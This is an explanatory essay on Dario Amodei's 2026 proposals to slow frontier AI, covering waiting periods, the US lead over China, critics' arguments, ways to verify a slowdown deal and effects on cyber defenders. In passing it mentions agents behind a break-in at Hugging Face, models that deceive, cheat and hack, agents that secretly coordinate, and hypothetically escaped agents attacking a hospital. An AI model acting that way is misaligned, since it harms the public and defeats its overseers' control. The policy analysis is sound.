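A country spends its lead when it accepts a delay that its rival doesn't share in order to take more care. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead, a 90-day wait delays the next American model by the full 90 days, and China doesn't slow down. American defenders then get the next model four months before China has an equal one. With a 60-day wait, they get it five months before.

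Software makers can use the current model from the first day to patch the flaws it finds, and China still needs seven months to match that model, so the wait takes no time away from patching. But the wait shortens the US lead on the next model, and the lead shrinks further with each wait. If American companies waited 90 days after every model and nothing slowed China, China would be ahead after the third wait.

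The US would probably lose less of its lead than that, because its companies could continue their research with older models during the delay, and the delay would also slow Chinese companies that copy American models.

### Amodei's reasons and proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI has improved much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors, and this progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which supports the claim that progress has sped up.

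The other reason is the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. An American company could then cause the kind of cyber disaster that the lead over China is supposed to prevent.

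Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study these faults. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, and that the United States would not lose its lead in a coordinated slowdown.

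With a seven-month lead, the United States could delay AI development by a year and stay ahead only if China slowed down too. If the United States delayed alone, China would end up five months ahead. A lead of 12 to 24 months, which Anthropic wants, might cover a one-year delay, but a two-year delay would use up all of it.

The September plan has three steps. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with roughly an employee's access, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies.

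In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He then outlines a law with five elements:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and they publicly disclose serious incidents.
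2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A waiting period, at first 60 to 90 days, applies before a much more capable model can help improve future ones. An agency could lengthen it substantially.
5. The law paces the frontier itself.

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block releases, training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure that prevents secret or arbitrary decisions. The June ban on Fable 5 shows why a company might want such a procedure. Under his proposal, states could pass stricter laws, and following the federal rules would not protect a company from lawsuits, according to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

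The waiting period covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid it by improving its models in steps too small to count.

#### Six weeks

Anthropic has already delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models.

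Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Unlike OpenAI's cancelled release in September, the delay is good evidence that a company can put caution first without an accident of its own forcing it to.

Some of this caution could preserve at least as much of the lead as it gives up, because a theft of the weights would end the lead in that model. If the delay sets progress back the full six weeks, about a fifth of a seven-month lead, better security would have to reduce the chance of theft by about 20 percentage points to make up for it on average. If the delay sets progress back only two or three days, as one estimate has it, a reduction of about one percentage point is enough.

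### Regulatory capture, or a gift to China

David Sacks, a White House adviser, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to their own advantage (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*). In September, he had asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). He said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

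Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can slow down alone, as Sacks says. But a company that does so can use only its own lead over its nearest rival. If OpenAI is one month behind Anthropic, Anthropic loses first place after a one-month delay, even though both companies are still six months ahead of China. To use more of the national lead, all the leading American companies have to slow down together. Amodei notes that some such agreements are legally difficult without government support.

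The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss. Large companies can afford audits and embedded evaluators more easily than small ones, and an agency that can block a model could favour the companies it knows best. Amodei also supports three bills to tighten export controls, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But the waiting period would most hurt the company with the strongest model, which has recently often been Anthropic.

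*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day. That could mean the people who know the technology best are worried, or that the largest companies would all benefit from the same rules. The details of a law, such as whether it exempts developers far behind the frontier, would be more useful for judging the limits than the companies' motives are.

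Other critics think Amodei's plan would help Beijing. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that a country can win the AI race either by making the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. Leavy writes that Amodei's plan would threaten the first route because no one can recall an open-weight model when something goes wrong, and the second because slowing down gives rivals time. China already leads in open-weight models, and Alibaba's Qwen had three billion downloads in six months.

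Leavy's first way of winning would make cyber security worse. If an American company published the weights of its best hacking model, Chinese hackers would have it the same day and defenders would have no time to prepare. Leavy's worry about lost time is reasonable, but how serious it is depends on how much each measure would slow progress.

### A lead of months and a problem of years

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's proposals a step in the right direction but far too small. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the actual postponement would be slightly longer.

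Waiting periods have a larger effect in the model. The figures below are medians and very uncertain. They assume a company waits after every improvement, however small.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

If China didn't slow down and the lead would otherwise be seven months, the longer wait would leave the United States five months ahead at the first milestone and two to three and a half months ahead at the second. By these estimates, the United States could adopt Amodei's waiting period and still be ahead, though defenders would have much less time to prepare for the most powerful models.

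Lifland's main objection is that such delays are too short to make AI safe. The AI Futures Project thinks researchers would need many years of slower development, rather than a year or two, to know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Since the American lead "is nowhere near that long", an agreement with China is probably necessary. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen, who presented the group's plan, as wanting to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year.

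The group would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, American companies would resume work, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. The pause is risky because, if Chinese companies continued at full speed, negotiations lasting longer than seven months would use up the whole lead before the two countries signed an agreement.

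Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how hard it is to make superintelligence safe, which nobody knows. Monitoring OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would have been much simpler, because the company already had the software to do it. A lead of a few months is long enough for precautions like that, whether Amodei or Lifland is right about superintelligence.

Amodei accepts that being the leading company gives Anthropic more influence over how careful other companies are, but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks that Anthropic's safety practices are still far from adequate, and that the extra speed is therefore a large drawback to accept in order to spread them.

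### What an agreement would have to verify

Staff at AI companies had asked for help with such agreements before Amodei did. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta called on the US government to develop tools for slowing AI down if that becomes necessary, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The number of signers later passed 1,300. The letter concerned automated AI research and asked for an international effort.

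Some signers went further than the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies must coordinate "to slow down the race" in order to survive, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. A slowdown is also harder, according to the article, because roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI.

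The Institute for Progress, or IFP, assessed the letter in August by splitting it into three claims:

- *Companies are close to fully automating AI research.* IFP finds some support for this. A simple forecast by METR has AI doing more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But it was unclear in August whether automation was already speeding up progress. Anthropic's tests suggested that it was, and Epoch AI's did not.
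- *Automation would bring serious risks.* IFP considers this plausible but hard to measure.
- *Being able to slow down is a good response.* IFP thinks this depends on how governments do it.

IFP proposes to define in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous. If a company crossed that threshold, it would move chips and staff to safety research, defence or new uses for existing models. Progress could still be much faster than today. IFP also wants a longer American lead, partly so that companies have time to do this. It thinks tighter export controls and action against distillation could, in the best case, extend the lead beyond two years.

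An agreement with China would need some way of catching cheats. Suppose that both countries promised to wait 90 days before using a new model for AI research. Each would have to know where the other's large collections of AI chips were, what those chips were doing, and which model was directing the research. IFP describes several methods:

- Meters in a data centre record, for example, how much power the chips draw, which gives clues to the kind of work they are doing.
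- Secure mechanisms inside the chips confirm how someone has used them.
- Inspectors rerun a small sample of jobs to see whether the results match what the other side reported.
- An AI system that both sides trust reads confidential records, reports only whether anyone has broken the agreement, and then erases its memory.

Samples can work well if cheating takes many jobs. If inspectors rerun a random share *f* of all jobs and the cheat needs *n* forbidden ones, the chance of catching at least one is

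1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Rerunning 1% of computing jobs gives a 63% chance of catching cheating that takes 100 forbidden jobs, and a 95% chance if it takes 300. This check can't catch jobs run in a secret data centre, so IFP wants intelligence agencies to use satellite images, heat sensors and records of chip sales to look for hidden chips.

None of these technologies is mature, and by one optimistic count barely 50 people worldwide work on them. IFP warns that without them, governments would have to rely on intrusive inspections or on shutting down data centres. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues, more optimistically, that human auditors with access to whole laboratories could enforce detailed limits now and would easily find forbidden training runs. That may be true, but a Chinese auditor inside Anthropic would also see the methods that keep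 Anthropic ahead, and an American auditor inside Moonshot would worry Beijing for similar reasons.

A slowdown agreement also wouldn't stop Chinese hackers from using the models they already have. Using an existing model to look for software flaws requires no new training, and its power use would probably look much like that of answering customers' questions.

#### Sharing safety devices

McGuire's example in the Financial Times, the warhead locks that the United States shared during the Cold War, suggests a more modest kind of cooperation. Sharing locks requires no inspections, because a government that wants control over its own weapons has good reason to use the locks. A promise to slow down would require inspections, because each side could gain by breaking it.

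It would make sense to share methods for keeping test agents off the internet, noticing when agents secretly coordinate, and recording accidents. These would make an accident in a Chinese laboratory less likely without giving China a better hacking model. Other safety methods would be riskier to share. For example, a technique that makes agents follow instructions more reliably over a long task would make them safer but also more useful to a spy.

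The two governments have begun to cooperate in this limited way. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged them to use a September dialogue, with Bessent leading the American side, to discuss loss of control and how to moderate the speed of AI development, though it did not expect a treaty. The White House has since established a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei's November essay welcomes. The hotline could help if escaped agents attacked a Chinese hospital and Beijing suspected the American government, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

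A larger agreement might conflict with export controls. If both countries stopped at the same time, the United States would stay ahead, so Beijing might demand chips in return for agreeing. Amodei wants to negotiate while keeping the controls. IFP thinks a longer lead would give Washington more leverage, but it could also make China less willing to stop while it is behind.

### Whether slower frontier work would hurt defenders

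Slower AI progress gives cyber defenders more time to patch the flaws that current models reveal. But if only the United States slows down, defenders also get the next model later, which leaves them less time to use it before attackers get an equal one.

To compare the effects, suppose again that a new model reveals an equal batch of flaws every six months and that China is seven months behind, but that the United States delays one model by three months. The table shows how many batches of patches the average system lacks on the day China matches that model:

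| | Half of exposed systems patched every 3 months | Half of exposed systems patched every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody waits | 0.26 | 2.3 |
| Only the United States waits | 0.46 | 2.4 |
| Both countries wait | 0.23 | 2.0 |

If the United States waits alone, organisations that patch quickly suffer most, because they lose three months they would have used well. Slow organisations are barely affected, since most of their exposure comes from older flaws, but they gain the most if both countries wait. If China partly depends on copying American models, the result lies somewhere between the last two rows.

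The calculation assumes that patches exist, but many flaws in open-source software have none. Maintainers have recently patched about 100 a month of the flaws Anthropic reported, so they would patch about 300 during a 90-day wait. Anthropic's existing models would keep finding flaws in that time, and at its recent pace it would send maintainers almost 2,000 more reports. So delaying the next model would not by itself let patching catch up.

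Moving resources to defence, as IFP suggests, could help more. In August IFP estimated that Chinese organisations could widely use a model as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026, which left about four months to prepare. For attacks on small company networks, the time was even shorter, because Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October. IFP proposes Operation Patchlight, a three-year national effort to find and fix flaws in open-source software with frontier AI. It would also use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. The translation would remove whole classes of flaws, but IFP aims to secure the most important libraries by 2030, years after today's lead will have run out.
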